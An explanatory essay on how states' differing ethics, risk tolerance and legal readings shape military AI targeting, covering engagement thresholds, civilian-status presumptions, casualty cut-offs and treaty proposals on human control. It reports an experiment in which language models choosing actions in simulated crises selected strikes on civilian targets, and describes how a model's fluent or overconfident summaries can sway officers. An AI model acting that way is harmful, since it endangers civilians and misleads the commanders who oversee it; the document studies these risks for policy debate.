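# Military AI and divergent national values: how states disagree on ethics, risk and escalation, and what they have agreed

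## What it means to align a military AI system, and with whose values

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use, whether to route supplies, sort intelligence, propose targets or fire weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists fielded systems from the United States, Israel, Ukraine, Russia, Iran, Turkey and Estonia, and Chinese and Indian systems at the demonstration stage. States broadly accept that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to all these uses. They agree much less about whom a force may attack and on what evidence, how much risk of error is tolerable, and when to threaten force or use more of it. So a system that behaves exactly as one government wants can look dangerous to that government's enemies, and sometimes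 to its allies.

A hypothetical case based on a real disagreement illustrates this. American and French troops hold neighbouring parts of a front and use the same target-recognition software, which searches drone video and lists enemy positions that a commander may strike. Their opponent has acquired a copy of the software. The developer included a rule that when the software detects a white flag over a position, it removes everyone there from the list. A white flag goes up over a trench whose occupants are still holding their rifles, and the software removes the trench from the list.

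The French officer is satisfied because France, like Belgium and Cameroon, treats a white flag as a sign of surrender, and the law forbids attacks on soldiers who surrender. The United States, like Canada and Côte d'Ivoire, treats it as a wish to negotiate. On that reading, the man with the flag may deserve safe passage, but the riflemen behind him have not surrendered, and the software has hidden a lawful target. The opposing commander, who expects faked surrenders, thinks any rule that can be triggered by waving a white cloth is a defect. The software has not malfunctioned in any of the three cases. The national readings of the white flag come from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that states have charged with protecting people in armed conflict.

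### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The software in the trench case is a decision-support system, which makes proposals that a human accepts or rejects. One real example is the Maven Smart System, an American platform that merges many data feeds for intelligence and targeting work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that it had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, including NATO allies. Such sharing is already routine enough to need training courses, and *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (NATO, 2025) describes one in Norway. Not every ally is keen. France has tested its own command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise, and AFCEA, a military communications association, quotes a French general asking whether to "adopt Maven blindly".

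Once a human has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. It strikes when its sensors detect a heat, shape, speed or radar signature that matches a stored target profile. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-firing guns that defend warships against incoming missiles, can work this way. Landmines do too, which is why the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons doesn't require AI. The ICRC says that, except for mines, these weapons are currently used mostly against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians, and that an operator almost always watches and can intervene.

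Much military AI fits neither description. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* also lists logistics, surveillance and cyber operations as military uses of AI, and *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes drones that navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps. Navigation alone does not make a weapon autonomous. The same drones come closer to being autonomous weapons when they lock on to a target and keep flying at it after jamming cuts the link to the operator, but they do not qualify as long as a human chose the target. They would qualify if a software update let them choose among the vehicles they recognise.

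There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the boundary between such weapons and decision-support software can blur in use. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) separates the two by when they operate in the targeting process. An autonomous weapon operates only while a force carries out an attack, and if it misidentifies a target, it can kill someone immediately. Decision-support software also operates earlier, when staff set goals and draw up target lists, and its misidentifications kill only if someone acts on them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would drop much of this distinction and count the whole chain of software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would put Maven in the same legal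 category as a ship's gun.

### What alignment means

AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system behave as intended. Programmers train a modern AI system on examples rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so what it learns may differ from what they meant to teach. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that is trained on forest scenes and then misidentifies vehicles in a desert.

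*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes a way to judge when military AI is fit for service, defines alignment as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. In plainer terms, it says an aligned AI "will do what we want it to do". The paper says complete assurance of this is arguably impossible in an open-ended environment. It suggests setting a test standard instead, for example that extensive testing finds no breach of certain constraints, and acknowledges that a heavily constrained system may be less effective.

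All of that concerns the technical question of whether the system does what someone intended. The definition does not specify who "we" are. Whose intention should count, and under which values, is a normative question that testing cannot answer. Engineers can use video to measure how often the software spots a white flag, but not to determine whether a white flag ought to take a trench off the list.

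In practice the two questions are hard to separate, because testers can't count errors until someone decides what an error is. Suppose the software works exactly as designed, and testers run it on 1,000 video clips, 100 of which show a white flag over armed soldiers. It scores 1,000 if French officers labelled the clips, but 900 if the labels came from American officers who disagree with the French only about the flag. An engineer who saw only the second score would report a 10 per cent error rate and look for a bug.

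### Who instructs the system

A military AI system receives its instructions in layers, each written by different people. The outermost layer is international law, which binds the people who use the system, not the software. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* states that these people have the duty to comply and must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful.

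The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets national policy on these weapons from design and testing through to use. The department first issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. European governments have generally shown more restraint than Washington over military AI, according to the German Marshall Fund (2026), although the European Union has issued no explicit rules for it. The Fund warns that without at least a baseline standard for specific uses, allies will struggle to field equipment that works together.

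Rules of engagement rank below policy and are a state's orders to its forces on when and how they may use force. They are often stricter than the law. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the directive requires anyone who authorises or operates a weapon it covers to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

Another possible target for alignment is the commander's intent, the stated purpose of a particular operation, which lets subordinates adapt when the plan fails. Some military researchers would give it more weight. Diplomats and campaigners usually discuss the human role in using force as "human control", often "meaningful human control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that this idea falls short in military settings and holds back useful systems, and propose "meaningful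 human command" instead.

The last layer is the behaviour that a developer trained into the model. Unlike the other layers, which officials and officers write in words for people who can ask what the words mean, this one consists of numbers inside the model. Its origins may also have nothing to do with war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that many military systems rest on models and tools from civilian research, often without the researchers' knowledge.

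Trained behaviour can therefore conflict with an order without anyone having disobeyed. For example, a model might learn from footage of a road where, for weeks, nearly every utility truck carried soldiers, and so rank all such trucks as likely targets. The rules of engagement might forbid a strike on a civilian type of vehicle until someone has confirmed what it is carrying that day. If refugees then flee down the road in the same make of truck, the model will put them at the top of the target list.

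The rules of engagement formally take precedence, but the commander sees the list first, perhaps with minutes to decide. The ICRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it, and says that stress worsens it. A commander under stress may approve the list without making the check required by the rules. The ICRC also warns that training data can quickly lose their value once fighting starts, because each side tries to do what the other does not expect.

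### Agreed legal words, different judgements

The law of war may not settle whose values count, even though nearly everyone accepts its main rules. Three of them govern attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Each contains a word that someone has to interpret for each attack.

Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction or capture would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets this test almost anywhere, but a civilian truck that an army has borrowed to move troops meets it only while it is moving them. Judging whether a person may be attacked is harder. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a base during a war. A camera would record the same theft whatever his motive.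 But the law still protects him from attack if he wants to sell the weapons for private gain, while he is a lawful target during the theft if he means to help the enemy.

The proportionality rule forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. States have argued for decades over what counts as the advantage of a single strike. Ten of them, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that an attacker should assess the advantage of the attack as a whole, and the United States takes the same position in its law-of-war manual. The ICRC accepts this only where the "whole" is a finite event with defined limits.

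How broadly "the attack" is defined affects how many civilian deaths targeting software will permit. Destroying one radar may gain an air force very little if neighbouring radars cover the gap, while destroying all ten opens the airspace. Software that credits each strike with a share of that larger gain will permit more civilian deaths per radar than software that values each radar alone. The ICRC would allow the wider view in this example because the ten radars form one air-defence system. It would not allow a developer to extend "the attack" to a whole campaign, so a programmer has to draw a line somewhere between the two.

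Experts disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable in war, even when the facts and the frame are fixed. Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic specialists from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 members of the American public, and asked how many civilian deaths would be acceptable. Their article, *Unreliable protection* (2020), reports that neither the academics nor the officers reached reasonable agreement. Israeli officers tolerated fewer deaths than American ones, according to *Study Reveals*, an account by the Israel Democracy Institute, where the work was done. Two scenarios and two armies are a thin basis for ranking nations, but the disagreement within each group is a reason to doubt that a developer could look up the right exchange rate between civilian lives and military value. Sulitzeanu-Kenan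 himself said that "nobody can actually say what this number should be."

Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the same institute, would stop looking for the number and have the rule focus on the process before an attack and the investigation after it. Allies could probably agree on much of that. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on computational models can displace the qualitative judgement that the law requires. Yet some states already compute casualty estimates for their commanders, and the ICRC does not object to this as long as the estimate remains one source among several. A computer can estimate how many people are in a building, but the person responsible for the strike must still judge whether that is too many.

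Precautions in attack are the steps a force must take to spare civilians: verifying the target, choosing a less harmful weapon, giving warning where circumstances permit, and calling off a strike that turns out to be unlawful. The law requires every "feasible" precaution, meaning every one that is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A force with twenty drones overhead can verify more than a force with one, so the same software with the same settings might satisfy the rule in one army and breach it in another.

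### What states disagree about, and where they meet

Three broader differences between states underlie these judgements. States disagree about the ethics of force, including whom it is right to attack and whether a machine may ever select the target. They also tolerate different levels of risk, which partly determines a system's engagement threshold, or how probable it must be that a target is lawful before the system attacks or recommends an attack. Finally, they differ in deterrence doctrine, their policy on what to threaten, and when, to prevent an attack. Software that recommends escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, might therefore be faulty under one doctrine and correct under another.

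Governments discuss these differences in several forums. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty whose 128 parties discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva and decide by consensus. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November 2026 they settled for more talks until 2028. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, deals with both autonomous weapons and military AI in general, mainly through its First Committee. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits also cover military AI in general, and were held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026.

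The Geneva talks would largely not cover the software in the trench case, because it only makes recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun found that the international debate still centred on autonomous weapons, and they urged states to consider whether decision-support systems need a separate process.

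## How a state's tolerance for risk enters a weapon's settings

Target-recognition software usually gives a score, such as 0.85, and someone has to set the engagement threshold that the score must pass. Engineering alone can't settle whether that threshold should be 0.5 or 0.95. The choice depends on how bad the weapon's owner thinks it would be to attack the wrong thing or to miss a real target.

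### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a target is lawful. Let W be the cost that a state assigns to a wrongful attack, and M the cost it assigns to sparing a real threat. If the force attacks, it has a 1 − p chance of being wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p)W. If it holds fire, the expected cost is pM. Attacking is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)W is less than pM, which rearranges to:

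p > W/(W + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio W/M, which is how bad the state thinks a wrongful attack is relative to a missed threat. A state that thinks both mistakes equally bad has a ratio of 1 and attacks above a threshold of 0.5. If it thinks a wrongful attack is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, and at nineteen times as bad it is 0.95.

Suppose three states with these ratios buy the same system, and in a week it makes 1,000 detections for each of them, scoring 200 at 0.97, 300 at 0.85 and 500 at 0.6. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the system is well calibrated, meaning that 85 per cent of the detections it scores at 0.85 are lawful targets, and likewise for the other scores.

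The strict state attacks only the 200 detections at 0.97. It expects 6 wrongful attacks and spares 555 real threats among the rest. The middle state attacks 500, expects 51 wrongful attacks and spares 300 threats. The lax state attacks all 1,000, expects 251 wrongful attacks and spares no threats. The table shows the total harm from each policy on each state's own scale, where a spared threat counts as 1.

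| Policy | Wrongful attacks | Threats spared | Cost to strict state (W = 19) | Cost to middle state (W = 4) | Cost to lax state (W = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 200 | 6 | 555 | 669 | 579 | 561 |
| Attack 500 | 51 | 300 | 1,269 | 504 | 351 |
| Attack 1,000 | 251 | 0 | 4,769 | 1,004 | 251 |

Each of the three states rates its own policy best, and each system does exactly what its owner wants. The strict state considers the lax policy about seven times as bad as its own, while the lax state considers the strict policy more than twice as bad as attacking everything. More testing would not settle their disagreement, because the states already agree on how many wrongful attacks and spared threats each policy produces.

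### Costs, facts and law

Two states that weigh errors in the same way can still have systems that behave differently, because the systems' probabilities differ. One army may have a second sensor that shows many of the detections scored at 0.6 to be almost certainly lawful targets or almost certainly not. The scores may also be wrong. Suppose the middle state moves its system from forest to desert, where only 70 per cent of the detections scored at 0.85 are lawful targets. The system keeps attacking them and makes 90 wrongful attacks in that group instead of 45. The state would want it to hold fire at a true probability of 0.7, so this is a defect even by the state's own standard.

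A strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 seems to have been an error of this factual kind, whether or not AI had any part in it. It killed at least 175 people, according to *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026), which relays a *New York Times* report that American officers had based the coordinates on outdated intelligence. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base, but a wall had separated the two since 2016. If the planners were confident that the school was still part of the base, no plausible value of W would have prevented the strike. A state's values still affect the risk of such errors, because the state decides how much effort to spend on keeping its data current. Kumar wants investigators to ask whether cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff contributed.

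States may also agree on the facts and the harms at stake and still disagree about what is lawful. The United States holds that objects that economically sustain an enemy's war effort may be military objectives, while many other states and lawyers require a closer link to military action, as Just Security's *A Targeting Primer on the Iran War* explains. Given the same photograph of a tanker carrying an enemy's oil for export, software built on the American view might put p near 1, while software built on the narrower view might put it near 0. Such differences also exist within alliances. The United States has entered reservations to *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting doctrine, over its definitions of "target" and "distinction".

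An outsider who sees only the strikes can't easily tell these causes apart. Fifty-one civilian deaths might result from a deliberate threshold of 0.8, a badly calibrated system with a threshold of 0.95, or a legal view that some of the dead were lawful targets. Retraining would help only if the cause was bad calibration.

### The presumption of civilian status

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and binds 174 states, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if the person's status is in doubt. A similar presumption applies to objects normally used by civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to the treaty, and lawyers disagree about whether the rule on persons still binds them as customary law, which arises from the general practice of states.

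National manuals word the rule differently. *Redefining Doubt*, published on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog at the US Military Academy at West Point, collects the variants. The British manual requires substantial doubt before a person gets the benefit of it. Australia's gives the "benefit of the doubt" to anyone whose character is undecided. Russia and Ukraine both use a phrase almost identical to the treaty's, so their wording would not help an engineer guess what threshold either army would choose.

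The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" in customary law. The United States reversed this position in July 2023, and the Manual has since required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Commanders may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, stressed in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* that the law does not prevent timely decisions in high-intensity conflict.

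*DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) called the change a mistake that could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. Brian Cox, a former military lawyer, complained in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status* that the Manual gives no precise standard for overcoming the presumption. The practical effect may be modest. Voss (2023) compares the two editions in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* and concludes that an attack would seem to require the same evidence under both, although starting from civilian status might make commanders more careful.

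The presumption was still the Pentagon's guidance in April 2026, when Kumar cited it, but related policy had changed. The Trump administration ended the department's civilian-harm programme in 2025. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that it also lowered the level of authorisation required for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) adds that the reaction may lead to a partial restoration. A state can evidently change how much risk it accepts without revising its legal manual. The department told Congress in August 2026 that it had "a strong record of compliance with the law of war", but *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) disputes this.

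### Why a low expected cost does not make an attack lawful

The legal treatment of doubt does resemble the formula in one respect. The Manual lists circumstances that affect how much doubt is reasonable, including the risk to civilians from a wrong decision, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The risk to civilians is close to W, and the other two make up much of M. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, concludes in Articles of War's *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (2023) that an attacker may accept more doubt when the target is more valuable. Under the formula, even the strict state, with W at 19, would lower its threshold from 0.95 to 0.5 for a missile launcher if it thought sparing the launcher was as bad as a wrongful attack.

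For that reason Schmitt rejects the idea of one fixed threshold for all attacks. American practice has varied, from "reasonable certainty" on a rules-of-engagement card in Iraq to "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes. Voss doubts that anyone could set specific levels before an operation, because what is reasonable depends so much on the situation. This is awkward for autonomous weapons, because once they are out of contact they can apply only the numbers or rules that someone gave them beforehand.

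The formula also permits attacks that the law forbids. If a state set W at a quarter of M, the threshold would be 0.2, and the state could attack people who are probably civilians. The law requires a reasonable belief that the target is lawful, however little weight a government gives to civilians.

The formula also omits the option of looking again. If a score of 0.85 clears the threshold but a drone could settle the question by circling for ten more minutes, the attacker has to wait if that is feasible. An engineer could add the benefits and drawbacks of waiting to the calculation, but the duty to verify would remain even if a state placed no value on the extra information.

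A high probability can also come from the wrong kind of evidence. If most civilians have left a town and 90 per cent of the remaining adults are fighters, software with no other information might score each adult at 0.9, and the middle state would then attack them all. The presumption requires information that a particular person is a lawful target, which a headcount of the town probably does not provide. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) gives a related example of a soldier who takes someone for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him. The soldier may be right by luck, but his belief is unjustified because the charity treats combatants too. The paper suggests that a drone which normally combines its own camera with a human operator and other intelligence may have to withdraw when only the camera is left.

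### The casualty cut-off

So far p has described only the target, but there may be civilians near a lawful target. For them, American forces have used another number, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Staff estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. If the estimate exceeds the cut-off, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). The cut-off varies with the theatre, the period and the mission.

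Suppose two armies find the same command post in a block of flats. Both are 97 per cent sure of the identification and expect a strike to kill 12 civilians. In the army with a cut-off of 5 expected civilian deaths, the officer on duty must send the request to the minister. In the army with a cut-off of 20, the officer may approve it at once. Neither cut-off determines whether the strike is proportionate. Twelve deaths might be excessive for destroying a radio relay but not for destroying the headquarters of an offensive, so a strike below the cut-off can be unlawful and one above it lawful. A programmer who treats the cut-off as permission to attack is therefore misusing a rule about who can approve a strike.

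A single estimate can also cover different kinds of risk. Ten expected deaths may mean that ten people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that a shelter holding a hundred people lies under the building. Two states with the same cut-off could view the second risk quite differently.

Military doctrine treats collateral damage estimates with some caution. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its estimation method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) divides responsibility for the estimates among several bodies, including the regional commands and a technical group on munitions effects. The Pentagon removed the numerical cut-off from its doctrine in 2018, Defense Daily reports, and officials later discussed whether to restore it or find a non-numerical measure.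 Someone must still decide who may approve how much harm, but that decision is harder to inspect without the number.

An autonomous weapon may leave nobody able to estimate the harm an attack will do to people near the target. Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a weapon that circles for 24 hours over 100 square miles in search of tanks. The commander who launches it does not know where it will find a tank or who will be nearby. She could confine it to empty ground or program it to hold fire when it detects people, but she would still be deciding in advance how much harm to tolerate.

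A commander may have an estimate of the harm and still be unable to tell whether it would be excessive. Giving her a broad margin of judgement does not settle whether she may then attack or must refrain, according to a Just Security article on doubt about proportionality. Software needs a default for the same situation, and whoever writes it decides whether doubt permits or rules out an attack.

### Settings that nobody typed in

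A language model that only ranks or describes targets may have no engagement threshold, but it still has to weigh certainty against value. Suppose it multiplies the probability that a target is lawful by the target's military value. A possible commander with a probability of 0.6 and a value of 10 scores 6, and so ranks above a rifleman with a probability of 0.97 and a value of 1, who scores 0.97. If the model sorted by probability alone, the rifleman would come first. An officer with time and ammunition for twenty strikes will probably start at the top of the list, so the cutoff after the twentieth target acts as a threshold that nobody chose.

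A model's description of a scene can shift a decision just as much. A model might summarise a blurred video as "two men with rifles" when the camera shows only two men carrying long objects, and an officer relying on the summary would not know that the identification was uncertain. Even an accurate summary can influence the officer through its wording, since "probably a mortar crew" and "a three in twenty chance that these are civilians" may express the same estimate. Drinkall cites psychological research in which people decided differently depending on whether information was framed as gains or losses, and warns that a model's fluent justification may persuade an officer to accept a course of action uncritically.

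In Drinkall's experiment, three language models that are now well behind the state of the art chose military actions in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. A simulated measure of expected civilian deaths averaged 28.4 for Llama 3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. These were general-purpose models in invented crises, and they selected actions themselves instead of advising an officer, so the figures do not show how a fielded system would behave. They do support Drinkall's conclusion that an armed force which picks a model also picks a tolerance for civilian harm. A buyer who compared models only on speed and accuracy would miss this difference between them.

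Officers may find it hard to notice either. Articles of War's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot* asks how far commanders can be expected to scrutinize data from private companies, and who can still meaningfully question these systems.

### Whether the formula puts a price on lives

Many people will find this exercise repellent, because W looks like a value placed on a civilian's life. One argument from human dignity is that people must never become objects of instrumental calculation. Another is that a decision to kill must come from a human who deliberates and can answer for it. On a more technical legal point, Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, criticise the tendency to treat certainty as a single threshold. The Pentagon itself cautions in its Manual that judging whether harm is excessive does not necessarily lend itself to quantitative analysis, because it means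 comparing unlike things.

The usual reply is that a force has such a number even if nobody writes it down. If it regularly attacks when the probability that a target is a threat is 0.85 and holds fire when it is 0.6, with similar targets and similar stakes, it behaves as if a wrongful attack were between 1.5 and about 5.7 times as bad as a missed threat, even if its officers have never thought in those terms. Once someone works out the ratio, ministers, allies and courts can argue about it, which is difficult when it exists only as habit or as weights inside a model.

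That is a good defence of using the formula to examine a policy, but it doesn't justify any particular attack. Nor does it answer someone who thinks a machine should never select a person as a target. That person objects to a machine making the decision, and a higher W wouldn't address this. Raising W towards infinity would push the threshold towards 1 and stop nearly all attacks, including those a human had carefully considered. The state that sets W is also rarely the one whose civilians are harmed by its mistakes.

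## The case for one binding rule on human control

Many governments want a treaty that requires human control of autonomous weapons everywhere, rather than leaving each state to decide for itself when a machine may choose whom to attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a paper by an international coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Far fewer, just over 70, have accepted the draft text that a CCW expert group began writing in 2024 as a basis for negotiations.

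In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new CCW protocol over 25 days of meetings in 2027. Their plan contained no prohibitions of its own and would have built on the expert group's work, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), an article in a newsletter that favours a treaty. Pakistan was among the 42 parties that had already called the group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland, *Working paper*, 2025). At the November 2026 conference, Pakistan said the convention's credibility depended on the decision on autonomous weapons. The conference did not agree to negotiate (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026).

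António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, first called jointly for new rules on autonomous weapons in 2023 and repeated the call in August 2026. They do not want to ban all of them. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning the worst of these weapons and restricting the rest.

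### Human dignity

The ICRC and UN appeal of August 2026 describes the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a "moral red line". A soldier about to kill someone can recognise a fellow human being and hold back, whereas a machine can only match sensor readings to a profile. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) identifies algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity as two risks of weapons that target people. Better training data might stop a weapon from treating one ethnic group's clothing as a sign of a fighter. But the dignity objection would remain even if the weapon never made a mistake, and it applies to enemy soldiers as much as to civilians.

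One difficulty is that soldiers already kill people they never see. A gunner who shells a map reference twenty kilometres away doesn't recognise anyone's humanity either. Supporters can reply that somebody at least chose that place and time, with some idea of who was there, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target later. This difference is real but may be only one of degree.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with the ICRC's own proposal, which would let an autonomous weapon destroy a tank with its crew inside. The ICRC has a legal reason for treating tanks and soldiers differently. A tank usually remains a lawful target, while a soldier may be wounded or surrender seconds before the strike. The distinction also has a precedent in a 1997 treaty that bans mines set off by a person but not those set off by a vehicle, although vehicle-triggered mines kill people too.

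### Gaps in responsibility

Suppose an autonomous drone destroys an ambulance. The commander says she sent it to attack armoured vehicles, the programmer says the software passed its tests, and the military lawyer says he approved an earlier version. All three may be telling the truth. Their state is still responsible under international law, but a criminal conviction usually requires proof that a particular person meant to carry out an unlawful attack or knew it would happen. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that responsibility is only possible where there is meaningful human control.

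The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft as of December 2025, says that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It would require states to put every autonomous weapon under a responsible human chain of command, train operators in the weapon's limits, and investigate incidents that may have broken the law. These rules would weaken the commander's excuse, because she should have learned before the launch how well the drone tells an ambulance from an armoured vehicle.

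A binding rule on human control would not guarantee that someone is guilty of a crime when an attack goes wrong. A soldier who fires on an ambulance through an honest and reasonable mistake generally commits no crime. Supporters of a treaty therefore need to show that autonomy makes such blameless disasters more common, and they rely mainly on the claim that autonomous weapons are hard to predict.

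### Unpredictability

Someone who launches an autonomous weapon probably does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon, so the commander must judge at activation whether every strike it might make, over the whole area and period, would be lawful. She cannot do so if the weapon keeps learning after launch, or if it belongs to a swarm whose behaviour emerges from how its members interact. The ICRC compares using a weapon that nobody can understand or predict to firing blind. In war, the enemy will also try to hack the weapon and deceive its sensors, which makes its behaviour even harder to predict.

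A low error rate in tests may not reassure the commander much. Suppose she launches 100 drones, each making one strike with a 1 per cent chance of hitting something protected. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. But the drones run the same software, so their errors may cluster. If the software mistakes combine harvesters for missile launchers, the drones might make no errors all spring and then dozens on one afternoon in August. Even if the average error rate were accurate, the commander could infer very little from it about that afternoon.

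The ICRC applies this argument broadly, listing weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. That might include a missile-defence gun whose software was trained on examples and then frozen, though such software could well be more dependable than a crude heat sensor that involves no learning. The December 2025 draft is narrower and prohibits the use of a weapon only if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Much would then depend on how well the user had to understand the weapon. Article 36 (2025), a British disarmament group, had complained that an earlier version lacked a clear requirement on this. The December version says states "should" ensure such understanding through testing and training, which is weaker than "must".

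### Leaving each state to set its own standard

States disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. For instance, not everyone shares the ICRC's view that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. If a drone will circle for six hours before it finds a target, then on the ICRC's view the commander has to consider all six hours before she launches it. A government that dates the attack from the moment the drone selects a target might accept a much vaguer assessment at launch. Governments holding either view could sincerely say they comply with the law. The ICRC wants a treaty partly so that states write down a common understanding.

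Competition is also a problem. Two rivals might each prefer that neither send drones to hunt people, yet each may build such drones because it expects the other to. The ICRC thinks this has kept some military powers from giving up landmines. A common rule could help both if each had reason to believe the other would keep it.

Clear rules might also benefit companies. The ICRC argues that they would save developers from expensive redesigns and promote shared standards across countries. This may help explain why the idea appeals to some weapons buyers as well as to people who campaign against weapons. Løvold reports that Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called in September 2026 for rules that "preserve meaningful human control".

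### How the two tiers would work

The proposal has two tiers, prohibitions and restrictions. A government applying it to a new weapon would first ask whether the weapon can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. If it can, it counts as autonomous, even if a human set the target's parameters beforehand.

The government would then ask whether the weapon is prohibited. For example, a swarm of armed drones might search for and attack military vehicles, using sensor data gathered during the flight to change its criteria for identifying them. At launch, nobody could say what it might attack three hours later. The draft would forbid its use because nobody could anticipate or limit its effects.

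A drone that searches a town for anyone holding a rifle is a harder case. The draft would not automatically rule it out, since a commander might argue that she had limited its effects well enough. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would ban it outright. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains a clause against any system that is triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, or whose target profile represents people. The clause would apply regardless of the size of the area or the quality of the camera.

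A weapon that is not prohibited falls under the second tier, which lets governments use it within limits. One example is a drone that homes in on air-defence radar signals. The draft says states should restrict the kinds of target it attacks, the area and duration of its mission, and the number of strikes. Only a human should be able to make significant changes to the mission's parameters, and the drone should have an off switch or be able to destroy or disable itself. A commander might send it over a ten-kilometre square of desert for 40 minutes, with permission for one strike. The time limit makes the area limit more effective, because desert that was empty at launch will probably still be empty 40 minutes later, whereas refugees could reach it within two days.

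The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. Its working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon launched while the bus is carrying soldiers might strike it when it is carrying civilians again. The December 2025 draft contained a version of this restriction, but the July 2026 draft did not, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

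Under the draft, states should also test the weapon in realistic conditions, review whether it is lawful, and review it again after any modification that significantly affects how it finds or attacks targets. The version that the expert group adopted in September 2026 was considerably weaker, according to Løvold.

### A shared minimum for states with different ethics

Such a treaty would leave states free to set stricter rules for themselves. The strict, middle and lax states in the earlier example could all join. The strict state could still require a probability of 0.95 before its radar-hunting drone attacked, and the others could use lower thresholds as long as they met the law's existing standard. Under the ICRC's version, none of them could field the rifle-hunting drone. A fourth state that objected to machines selecting any target could ban its own forces from using autonomous weapons.

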